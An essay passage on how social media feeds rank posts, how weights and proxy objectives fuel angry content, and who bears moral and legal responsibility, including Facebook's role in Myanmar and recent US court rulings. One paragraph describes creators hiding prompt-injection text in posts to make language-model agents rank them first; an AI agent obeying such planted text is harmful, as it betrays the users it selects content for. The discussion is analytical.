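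Facebook later lowered the weight of the "angry" emoji to 1.5 and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before. The Cato Institute objects to blaming the original weight, because Facebook gave every emoji reaction the same five points and people used "Love" 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry", so the angry emoji contributed few of the points overall. But a feed ranks individual posts, and a post that draws mostly angry reactions benefits from their weight however many "Love" reactions other posts get. Setting the emoji's weight to zero also doesn't reduce the weight of an angry comment, which counted six times as much as an emoji reaction under the 2018 weights.

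X's code releases show what staff can still set by hand when a model derived from a chatbot makes the predictions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. In the August 2026 release, the weight is still 0.5 for a like but 5 for a reply, so a reply counts ten times as much as a like, down from 27 times.

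That is a cut of nearly two-thirds, but it would not reorder the two posts in the opening example. With the 2023 weights, post X scores 0.32 and post Y, which draws more replies, scores 0.70. Y still ranks first with the August weights. The comparison between years is rough because the platform also changed the models and the other signals in the sum.

X's engineers wrote in May 2026 that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics from the system. Features are the facts about a post or user that a model receives. X's model, which is based on the language model Grok, now learns what is relevant from users' past engagement. But people still choose the filters, the discounts and the weights used to add up the model's predictions. JOPR describes a recent example, in which the reply weight on two people's original posts rises from 5 to 20 if they follow each other.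 This favours quarrels between them as much as friendly conversation, because none of the 15 predictions in X's documentation separates a friendly reply from a hostile one.

Staff could move weight from replies to reading time instead. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, was glad that the 2023 formula apparently ignored how long people pause over a post, because people stare at things they would never share. The August code gives each predicted second 0.004 points, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it. A feed built on those predictions might still favour a quarrel that many people read to the end without joining.

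Outsiders have trouble telling which settings matter. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the finished timeline back through an older repository that X had updated in 2025. They found 13 places where the running system depended on something X had not published, such as a model or a list of labels. Even where the code showed a number, such as the 0.75 discount on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, X could override it in production. The repository also kept 2023 code that the 2025 system no longer used, so a reader could mistake an unused setting for a live one.

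### Changing the objective

Treating the feed as an agent draws attention to the gap between what it pursues and what people want. Replies are a proxy, or stand-in, for something harder to measure, such as good conversation. A proxy can work when a system selects mildly for it but fail when the system selects strongly. Suppose that, of 100 available posts, 60 are dull and have one reply each, 30 are good conversations with eight replies each, and 10 are quarrels with 20 replies each.

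| What the service shows | Good conversations | Quarrels | Share that are good conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 posts at random (average) | 12 | 4 | 30% |
| The 40 posts with most replies | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| The 10 posts with most replies | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Counting replies makes the feed much better than a random selection when the service picks 40 posts, but fills it with quarrels when it picks ten. Real feeds are more selective than that. X's, for example, narrows about 1,500 candidates to 50.

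Creators make the problem worse. If they learn that replies bring an audience and the number of quarrels rises from ten to 40, even the milder selection will show only quarrels. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target.

One remedy is to optimize for what users say they want when asked. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, this produced a calmer selection of posts but left attacks on the other political side about as common. Operators also can't ask about every post, so they have to predict most of the answers, and the prediction becomes a new proxy for what users want.

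Shortening the horizon removes an incentive to make people quarrelsome today to get more replies tomorrow, unless training accidentally restores it, as happened in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. But quarrels also bring replies today. If a quarrel brings one extra reply today but tires people so much that they write two fewer over the next month, a service that counts only today's replies will show the quarrel, while one that counts the whole month's will show the calm post. A longer horizon might therefore work better for this complaint.

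A penalty on influence, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested in simulation, could reduce how often a recommender makes calm people angry, but it would do little about people who already enjoy conflict. Calculating the penalty requires estimating how someone's tastes would have developed with a different feed, which nobody can observe. A strict penalty will also count against an article that changes a reader's mind with good evidence.

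Engineers can also use Kasirzadeh and Evans's test to look for unwanted strategies. They simulate the recommender and check whether it shows more angry posts when such posts make people more argumentative. The test can find only strategies that work through effects the simulation includes. For example, a simulation with a fixed stock of posts would have missed the Polish party's change of tone.

Even a well-tested feed has an operator with its own goals. Facebook's ranking gave extra credit to posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. In early tests, reducing this credit for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in spring 2020. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing a proposal to go further, but the company wouldn't launch it "if there was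 a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the meaningful-interactions metric). Staff who thought the metric was faulty had to show that their correction wouldn't lower it. If the company is the agent, as in List's account, its managers' targets need to change as well as the software's objective.

### How creators respond to a new weight

The two posts from the opening example show how changing the weights can work immediately and then lose its effect. Suppose post Y is combative and post X isn't, and the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 1 while a like stays at 1. X moves above Y the next time the service ranks them, even if nobody behaves differently and the company doesn't retrain the model.

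The second stage takes longer. Y's author loses readers and starts experimenting with new posts. One of these, post Z, mocks the other side in a way the author's own side enjoys, so it gets many likes and fewer replies.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post X (calm) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Post Y (picks a fight) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
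| Post Z (mocks the other side) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Under the old weights, Z would have ranked below Y, so the author had no reason to write it. Under the new weights, Z ranks above both other posts. People argue less in the replies, but a hostile post is back at the top of the feed. Its likes then enter users' histories and the data for the next model.

Adaptation can also help. X's author now reaches more people and may write more calm posts, and users who left because of the quarrels may return. The new weight doesn't determine which response will be stronger.

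Facebook would have struggled to foresee either response. Metz reports that the company tested the 2018 change three times on a subset of users, which gave publishers little reason to change their posts. Tests on whole countries would have revealed more. Facebook did later vary its ranking by country, and by the end of September 2018 it had identified 11 countries where it combined the new metric with more video.

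### Changing the rules of interaction

If the anger comes from how people respond to one another, a company can change what users can do. It can add friction, an extra step before an action, such as asking people to open an article before they share it. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. A rule like this doesn't require anyone to define anger, but it also slows the spread of useful posts, such as an appeal for a missing child.

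A company can also change what creators gain, for instance by paying them for returning readers instead of replies. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, studies how to write rules so that people who pursue their own interests bring about a chosen result.

Mechanism design's best-known successes are auctions. Suppose the highest bidder for a lamp wins it but pays only the second-highest bid, and the lamp is worth £50 to Ana. If she bids £50 and her strongest rival bids £40, she pays £40. Bidding £45 wouldn't lower that price, and if the rival bid £47, she would lose a lamp she would gladly have bought for £47. Bidding £60 changes the result only if her strongest rival bids between £50 and £60, and then she pays more than the lamp is worth to her. Her best plan is therefore to bid £50, whatever anyone else does. If everyone reasons this way, the lamp goes to the person who values it most,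 although nobody was trying to achieve that.

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, write that nobody has a general method for turning a desired group outcome into incentives for participants. They call the general problem largely open and count auctions, including eBay's, among the few solved cases. A partial solution for feeds therefore remains possible.

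Feeds lack several features that make the auction tractable. The auctioneer can assume that bidders want the lamp at a low price, whereas people post to earn money, win votes, keep up with friends or annoy someone. The auction's goal of giving the lamp to the person who values it most is precise, but a goal such as "less angry argument" is vague, and any measure of it becomes another proxy. Ana's best bid is the same whatever her rivals do, but the reward for a provocative post depends on what everyone else posts, since a provocative post may stand out more in a calm feed. The effect of a rule also depends on who already follows whom, as in Cinus and colleagues' simulations.

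A company that changes the rules of interaction has to experiment, and a rule that works in one community may fail in another. Working on the rules can also distract from a simpler fix. If a service gives replies a very high weight, lowering that weight is easier than redesigning how people share.

### Controls for users

Users who want to deal with the anger themselves can already give negative feedback. Narayanan noted that the 2023 formula gave a high weight to the prediction that someone would mark a post as not interesting, so a user could improve the feed by spending a little time rejecting posts. X has since added a page called "Under the Hood". Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, says it gives people who have posted at least ten times in the past month a file on how the ranking system has affected their posts and account. That may help a creator who suspects the platform of hiding their posts,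 but it doesn't let readers adjust their feeds.

Users' sense of control over a recommender can differ from the control they actually have. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing made users more satisfied, and other research in which users failed to notice large effects of controls that worked. An operator therefore can't tell whether a control works by asking users whether they like it. Users may also ask for something that harms them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a service that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should refuse that user's request for dieting videos, if research shows that such videos make the disorder worse.

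In 2025 and 2026, platforms began to accept instructions in ordinary language. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a user can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Language models make it possible to act on a request such as "fewer political fights, but keep my cousin's posts", which no slider could express. One way to do so is to have a model estimate how hostile each post is and subtract that from its score:

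new score = engagement score − w × hostility

If Y's hostility is 0.9, X's is 0.1, and a reply has a weight of 10, X ranks above Y only when w is above about 0.31. When w is 0.2, Y scores 0.37 and X scores 0.28. The system interprets the request correctly and lowers Y's score, but Y still ranks first. Because the operator chooses w, a feed that takes instructions from its user can remain mainly the operator's tool.

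Controls also have little effect on creators if few people use them. If most of the audience keeps the default feed, as most participants in the X experiment had done, creators will go on writing for that feed.

### Language models that choose for the user

The philosopher Seth Lazar and his co-authors propose a more thorough change, in which language-model agents find and select content according to preferences and values that people state in their own words. They argue that existing recommenders encourage mass surveillance, concentrate power in platforms, rely too narrowly on behaviour and undermine users' agency. If people can tell an agent what matters to them, the service has less need to infer it from their clicks.

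A recommender that takes its goal from the user could be more of an agent than today's feeds and also more the user's own tool. It might search several platforms, compare what it finds and plan a week's reading, whereas a ranking service only sorts the candidates it receives. Whether its goal comes only from the user depends on who supplies and controls it. If a company runs it and takes payments from publishers, it serves the company as well.

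Sun calls an assistant of this kind independent and user-aligned, and distinguishes it from agents that a platform builds to improve its own recommendations. He expects people to delegate purchases more than entertainment, because an agent can buy a laptop for someone but can't enjoy a video for them. In the Spotify paper *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) similarly think delegation works best when people can state their preferences in advance, a machine can check the result and mistakes do little harm. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions. A morning briefing on AI policy falls in the middle, so an agent can prepare it but the reader still judges it. Choosing what to watch tonight stays mostly with the person.

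An agent dealing with an angry feed would therefore work mainly as a filter, and it too would need a proxy for what the user wants. Sun gives the example of a user who asks for a reliable work laptop and gets the cheapest one with decent reviews, although they also cared about weight and appearance. An agent told to avoid angry arguments might similarly remove every political disagreement, including a debate the user would have valued.

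An agent also faces practical obstacles. It can't choose posts that a platform won't let it access. Reading posts takes a lot of computation, since 1,500 candidates of 40 words each come to 60,000 words, the length of a short novel, every time someone refreshes the feed. An agent also needs a lot of information about its user, and Sun warns that combining a person's history from several platforms creates new privacy risks.

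Creators would adapt to the agents, as they did to Facebook's weights. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect some to inflate the descriptions that agents read or to hide instructions in their content, which is called prompt injection. A post might contain text telling agents to rank it first. Even if agents resist such tricks and do what each user asks, the posts on a platform could still be angry. If a million people each ask not to see attacks on their own side, attacks on the other side will keep their audience.

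## Moral responsibility for what a feed does

Suppose a false rumour that a shop sells poisoned food spreads through a town's feeds, and a crowd wrecks the shop. "Who is responsible?" can mean who helped cause the damage, who deserves blame for it, or who has to explain it and pay for repairs, and these can be different people.

A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by a faulty action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently.

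Cooper and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, treat accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum", such as an oversight committee or a journalist. The actor has to explain itself to the forum, which asks questions, passes judgement and sometimes imposes penalties. The actor need not have caused the harm directly. A manager may have to answer for an engineer's mistake because of her position, and a company may have to pay because it has the money.

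| | Helped cause the damage | To blame | Owes an explanation or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who invented the rumour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A neighbour who believed it and shared it | Yes | Little, if there was no reason to doubt it | Perhaps a correction |
| The company, if nothing like this had happened before | Yes, if its ranking spread the rumour | Perhaps not | An explanation, and perhaps help with repairs |
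| The company, if similar rumours had already led to two attacks | Yes, if its ranking spread the rumour | Yes, if it took no reasonable precautions | Yes |

The company may run identical software before the first attack and after the second. Its blame depends on what it has learned in between.

### The operator and other users of the tool

Describing a recommender system as a tool leads to a traditional rule, which Andreas Matthias sets out in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The operator of a machine is responsible while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle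 explodes. Matthias explains the difference by the operating manual, which for a candle is common knowledge. Operators have control of a machine because they can learn from the manual what it will do.

The company that builds a recommender usually also runs it. Users get no manual that would let them predict what the feed will show them after a click. By Matthias's reasoning, users have taken over very little control, and the company has the responsibilities of both manufacturer and operator.

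Users are still responsible for what they do with the feed. A politician who writes cruel posts because the ranking favours them is using the company's tool for his own ends. He is to blame for the posts even though the company chose the weights, and his blame doesn't reduce the company's.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum lists four barriers to holding people accountable for software. One is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Another is "ownership without liability", in which companies own software but use its terms of service to deny responsibility for it.

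Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more plausible, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. If a skin cancer detector is supposed to be 94% accurate, its developers can say that any wrong diagnosis was expected. A company whose filter catches 94% of posts that incite violence could say the same about the other 6%. The company may be right about any single post, but it also decides how widely its ranking spreads the posts the filter misses.

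### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias thinks the traditional rule fails for machines that keep learning while in use. He imagines a lift system that uses reinforcement learning to shorten waiting times in an office tower. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings in response to the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the delay. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

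Anyone who describes a recommender as a learning agent can make the same argument. If the system chose a post by rules it learned for itself, the engineers may have been unable to foresee that choice.

But Matthias's example is a single event, while critics of feeds usually worry about a pattern of harm. Suppose a service shows a billion posts a day and one in a million incites violence. Staff can't predict which posts will do so, but if they know the rate, they should expect about 1,000 a day. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge isn't enough, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But people can be at fault without knowing what will happen in a particular case. A driver who speeds past a school every afternoon is at fault even if he doesn't know whether a child will step into the road.

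Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate point. It is the central point for feeds, because staff decide to launch a service in a country, choose its objective and keep it running after complaints, and they have time to think about each decision.

He also argues that society needs learning machines, because simpler programs can't diagnose cancer where there is no pathologist or manage sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower. This argument is less convincing for feeds, because people already use chronological feeds, even though these may be worse at finding interesting posts.

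The gap is most plausible when a harm is new and nobody had reason to expect it. Even then, who should pay is a separate question from who is to blame. Under strict liability, owners must pay for some kinds of damage even if they neither intended it nor could have prevented it, for instance when their property accidentally damages someone else's. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, so a gap in blame looks like a gap in both.

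### Accountable software and supervised software

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders tried to fill the gap by allowing software to be a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count a system as an agent if, at a chosen level of abstraction, it interacts with its environment, can change state without outside prompting and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. They model morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil to the extent that they don't. *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, a chapter that restates the position, describes such agents as possibly lacking free will, mental states and responsibility.

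Floridi and Sanders distinguish being accountable from being responsible. A recommender that keeps promoting incitement could be accountable as the source of the harm, and people could modify it, disconnect it or delete it, but blaming it would be pointless. Bovens uses "accountable" in a different sense, which doesn't fit a ranking service because it can't appear before a committee and justify itself.

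Johnson, who holds that computers are moral entities but never moral agents, would also let people repair or remove a harmful recommender. She worries that calling it an agent draws attention away from the people who made it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, raises the same worry by asking whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Floridi and Sanders's definition doesn't imply that it could, because identifying one source of a harm doesn't rule out others. But they also say little about what the designer owes people who are harmed, such as the shopkeeper with the broken windows.

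In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars and military robots act as agents, but under the supervision and authority of people. He compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together on the adult's initiative. Even if the child does most of the work, we hold the adult responsible. Staff at a platform similarly give the recommender its objective, monitor the results and can change or stop it, so they are responsible for what it does even if it selects every post.

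Nyholm's argument requires people to have the authority to supervise the system as a whole. A critic could object that nobody can supervise billions of selections, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone doing so. A company that has this authority but hires nobody who can read the language of the posts is itself at fault for failing to supervise the system.

### Many hands and shared structures

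Describing a feed as an emergent social process makes blame harder to assign because so many people contribute to what the feed does. Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to an accident, its most obvious causes may be far removed from the important decision.

Cooper and colleagues show how machine learning increases the number of people who shape a system. One group chooses the data and turns a vague aim into a task that a model can learn. Others select the type of model, train dozens of versions and keep the one that scores best on some measure. Another group monitors the model once it is in use. Any of them may start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. A bias in the data can grow at each later stage. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can work on, not as something unknowable.

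Better records could show which team set a weight. They would be less useful for assigning responsibility to the users and creators whose responses also shape a feed, since each may have contributed almost nothing and done nothing wrong.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for cases like this. Her example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) is a chain that runs from a shopper through a retailer, an importer, an exporter and several contractors to a garment worker in a hot, locked room. The factory owner says that competitors would undercut the factory if it paid higher wages. The retailer doesn't own the factory, and the shopper only bought a shirt. Young calls the result a structural injustice, in which people who mostly follow accepted rules together put a large group under threat of domination or deprivation.

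She distinguishes two models of responsibility. Under the "liability model", particular people deserve blame or punishment because their actions caused a harm, usually one that is over. Under the "social connection model", everyone who contributes to an unjust process has a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility mainly concerns the future, and people can meet it only by acting with others, because a single shopper's boycott won't raise anyone's wages. Even the victims can share it, and they have the strongest interest in change and often the best information.

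Under Young's model, people who reshare cruel posts, creators who write them and advertisers who pay for the space beside them would all bear some responsibility for what a feed does. None of them can change much alone. A news account that gives up provocative headlines loses readers to its rivals, much as a factory owner who raises wages loses orders. But the model covers only structural injustice, which puts people under threat of domination, so it doesn't apply to a feed that merely bores or irritates them.

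Sharing responsibility could give the most powerful party an excuse, and Young guards against this in two ways. She keeps the liability model for those who commit identifiable wrongs, so a violent factory manager can still be punished and the retailer can still be called on to help. She also says that degrees of responsibility depend partly on power to influence the process. An operator that can change a feed's weights for a billion people has far more of that power than any one of them.

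*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model still leads people to play down blame. Its example is the American electorate, which, as a political collective, voted to continue the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. The same could happen with feeds if a company responded to evidence of its own negligence by inviting everyone to discuss how to have healthier conversations.

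### From "nobody controls it" to "nobody is responsible"

Cristianini and colleagues regard a platform and its users as one agent. They raise, but leave open, the questions of who is responsible for that agent's behaviour if even its designers don't control it, and whether a company can reasonably be expected to keep false news off a system it can't steer.

Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry forest can't control which trees will burn, but is still to blame for the fire because anyone could have foreseen that it might spread. A company that doesn't decide each result of its feed may still control the feed in the sense of being able to prevent certain kinds of results. Meta's emergency changes in November 2020, for example, reduced views of misinformation without anyone choosing which posts each user would see.

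Blame depends most on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. If it couldn't reasonably have expected the harm and acted quickly once it found out, its lack of control may well mean it isn't to blame. That inference gets weaker with every warning the company receives.

Profiting from a risky activity supports a duty to pay for the harm it causes, even where fault is uncertain. Profit gives a company a reason to ignore warnings, and it seems unfair to let the company keep the gains while strangers bear the losses. But profit alone doesn't prove fault, since a baker who earns money from a loaf isn't at fault if a customer chokes on it.

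Anyone who can stop a harm has a duty to do so from the moment they gain that power, no matter who started it. Someone who buys a platform isn't to blame for last year's ranking, but is responsible for whether it continues.

### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The campaign drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, over 80% of those then living in northern Rakhine State, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission called for investigations of senior military officials for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. It described the role of social media as "significant" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

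Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reports that people linked to the military and to radical Buddhist nationalist groups flooded Facebook with posts that presented the Rohingya as invaders. One post called a human rights defender a traitor for allegedly cooperating with the UN mission. Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for his death. The mission repeatedly reported the post to Facebook and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective".

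Facebook, now Meta, commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy BSR, which published it in November 2018. BSR concluded that the company had not done enough before that year to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence offline, and Facebook agreed. BSR added that Facebook alone could not bring about the changes Myanmar needed.

Under the tool description, the people most responsible are the soldiers who killed people, the officers who ordered it, and the propagandists who used Facebook to prepare for the killings. Meta is also responsible because it built and ran the tool, and its choice of what to measure mattered. To support a local campaign for "flower speech", Facebook released stickers that users could place on hateful posts as a protest. According to an activist who promoted the campaign, the ranking counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the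 post, and showed the post to more people.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari treats recommender systems as agents. In *Nexus* (2024), he argues that Facebook's algorithms were more like newspaper editors than printing presses, because they promoted hatred when they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking lessons. He suggests that the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar was perhaps the first such campaign that was partly the fault of decisions by a non-human intelligence.

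Harari is right that the ranking did more than carry messages, but it is doubtful that the ranking was at fault. An editor who prints a call for murder understands what murder is, whereas a system that predicts clicks and comments can promote the same text without representing anyone's death. Cooper and colleagues object to blaming computers in general, and repeat Nissenbaum's comparison with blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is a cause, but looking for its intentions would distract from the person who fired it. Harari's comparison with an editor also implies that people are responsible, because a newspaper's owner answers for an editor who keeps printing incitement after repeated complaints.

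Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't apply here, because Meta had many warnings. Amnesty International documents that activists repeatedly approached the company between 2012 and 2017, including on visits to its California headquarters, where they said it risked contributing to a genocide. In July 2014, deadly riots followed in Mandalay after a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of rape, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. In mid-2014, Meta had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin.

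The internal documents that Amnesty quotes vary in how well they show what Meta knew. In 2016, before the atrocities, the company's researchers wrote that its recommendation systems "grow the problem" of extremism, though the research wasn't about Myanmar. An August 2019 memo attributes the spread of hate speech to virality, recommendations and the pursuit of engagement, but it does little to show what managers understood two years earlier. The same is true of a July 2019 estimate that Facebook acted against only about 2% of hate speech.

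The emergent description includes social history and users' actions, which the other two can leave out. Discrimination against the Rohingya was much older than Facebook, and thousands of people shared the posts. Some were hired propagandists, but many were ordinary users who believed what they read or, in some cases, probably passed on a rumour out of fear. Under Young's model, people who only shared posts would be responsible for helping to change what people in Myanmar accept as normal. Meta would have much more responsibility because it could have slowed resharing or hired moderators. Switching the service off would have been harder to justify, since so many people depended on it for other things.

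If a platform and its users form a single agent, the agent that spread the hatred included Rohingya users who were reporting it. Blaming that agent would mean blaming some of the victims. The company is a better candidate for blame, since it can make decisions, answer questions and pay compensation.

Nobody has measured how much of the violence would have happened if the feed had ranked posts differently. Amnesty's conclusion that Meta "substantially contributed" rests on testimony, the company's documents and the general design of its feed, and Amnesty is a campaigning organisation with a case to make. This uncertainty affects how much of the harm to attribute to Meta more than it affects whether Meta was at fault. A company that ignores explicit warnings of mass violence has acted badly even if the violence would have been nearly as bad without the company's involvement.

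Meta has acknowledged part of this but has not given a full account. When Amnesty asked what it had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred, the company replied that it couldn't discuss that period because of litigation, and pointed to its investments since then. Meta had also refused a request from Rohingya refugees for a million dollars for education in the camps. Sawyeddollah, a 21-year-old refugee, told Amnesty that Facebook could not remake the refugees' lives, and that students needed education to do that themselves.

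### How wording shifts blame

Public arguments about responsibility also depend on which description people have heard. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues described the same AI art system to some participants as a tool that an artist used, and to others as an agent that created the work. Participants who read about an agent assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technology's developers.

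The study concerned art, where people may be more eager to claim responsibility than to avoid it. If the effect carries over to feeds, calling a recommender an agent could move blame from the executives who use it to the engineers who built it, though both work for the same company.

Langer and colleagues (2022) found that the name given to a decision-making system changed how complex people thought it was and how far they trusted it. Their two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, called the same systems "algorithms", "computer programs" or "artificial intelligence", among other names. People may well excuse more mistakes by a system they think nobody could fully understand, though neither result is a measure of blame.

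Users also have their own theories of how recommender systems work. Siles and colleagues (2020) interviewed 30 Spotify users in Costa Rica, held focus groups with 22 and asked people to draw how they thought its recommendations worked. Some pictured Spotify as a social being that watched them and made suggestions based on what it saw. Others pictured a machine that they could train by giving it the right signals. Siles and colleagues didn't ask whom either group would blame for a bad playlist. Someone who sees Spotify as a watcher might resent it, while someone who sees it as a machine might conclude that they had trained it badly, even if the company had just changed the weights.

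## How courts and regulators classify feeds

How a court describes a feed can decide whether a case goes ahead. Judges have called feeds infrastructure, mirrors, a company's own speech, the automated editing of other people's speech, and designed products.

Most of these rulings come from the United States and concern two laws. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. This departs from the older common-law rule that anyone who disseminates another person's defamatory or otherwise unlawful material can be liable as if they had written it (Walker, 2026). The First Amendment limits how governments can regulate speech, and it can also protect a platform's choices about which posts to host and how to present them (Congressional Research Service, *First Amendment Challenges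 to Regulation of Social Media*, 2026). If a law restricts speech because of its message, the government must usually prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Companies use Section 230 mainly to defend against lawsuits, and the First Amendment mainly to challenge laws that restrict them. Describing a feed in a way that helps one argument can hurt the other. A company that calls its ranking its own speech has a better case against a law that restricts the ranking, but it will find it harder to argue that any harm came from somebody else's information.

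### Infrastructure and mirrors

In January 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, partly because their recommenders had matched Islamic State's posts with people likely to view them. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas called the algorithms "merely part of that infrastructure" through which all content passed, and wrote that they appeared agnostic about its nature. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong, and the Court found that the companies' general service to everybody did not meet that standard.

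Thomas described the algorithms as the plaintiffs had presented them, so the ruling isn't a general finding about how feeds work. A formula can ignore subject matter and still favour some posts over others, as Facebook's 2018 formula did when it gave weight to comments whether they were kind or cruel. The Court also didn't decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, though it had taken a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, to consider that question.

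Three years later, federal judge Edward Davila (2026) went further in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. On 5 August 2026 he refused to block a California law that Meta, TikTok and YouTube had challenged under the First Amendment. The law bars companies from giving an "addictive feed" to users they know are minors without a parent's consent. Such a feed selects or prioritises other users' posts and videos based on information about the user or the user's device. The law exempts private messages, some search results and items from creators the user has expressly asked to see.

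California classifies feeds by the data they use, not by whether they pursue a goal. Its definition covers a fixed collaborative filter that never learns, but not a most-popular list that is the same for everyone, even though that list ranks by clicks.

The First Amendment covers only expressive activity, so Davila asked what the companies were expressing. He summarised their answers as, roughly, "we think you will find this content interesting". In his view, the companies never decide what "this content" is. When a service shows someone a series of cat videos, he wrote, nobody in its boardroom has decided that cats are good. Meta's feed, like X's, combines predictions of how the user will respond into a score. Because those predictions come from the user's own records, he called the feed a "mirror" and, borrowing a phrase from earlier opinions, a "dumb pipe".

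The companies replied that their staff make expressive choices, such as telling the system to maximise engagement. Davila answered that such an objective carries no message. He contrasted it with content moderation, in which people write down what they disapprove of, such as nudity or hate speech, and exclude it. The law does not apply to moderation, and he rejected the companies' argument that moderation could not be separated from personalisation.

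Ranking depends on the weights on signals such as replies as well as on the user's records, so "mirror" describes it poorly. In the opening example, posts X and Y swapped places when the weight on replies changed, although the user's records stayed the same. In Milli and colleagues' audit, Twitter's ranking reflected users' clicks better than their considered interests.

But Davila's legal conclusion doesn't depend on the metaphor. A supermarket influences what people buy by putting sweets beside the till, and few people would call that a message. His conclusion is less convincing when a feed's weights reflect a view about what is worth reading. Facebook named its 2018 metric "meaningful social interactions", and a service that ranked posts by how much empathy they showed would be even harder to call a mirror. Judge Ryan Nelson allowed for such differences in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025),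 an earlier appeal over the same law. He placed feeds on a spectrum between those that express a platform's own message and those that reflect users' revealed preferences, and held that courts must examine each platform's feed individually.

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), objects that the Supreme Court had only postponed the question of personalised feeds, and that Davila treated the postponement as a reason to deny them protection. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, adds that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they enjoy. Davila's answer was that minors can still search for it, though searching works less well for things they wouldn't know to look for.

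The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence might change the result. The companies have appealed. Davila refused to suspend the law in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that in September the companies pressed the appeals court to suspend it.

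California has since passed another law. Starting in January 2027, it would bar platforms from giving autoplay and personalised feeds to users under 16. On 4 November, Google, Meta and TikTok sued to block the law, according to International Business Times' *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026).

### The company's own speech

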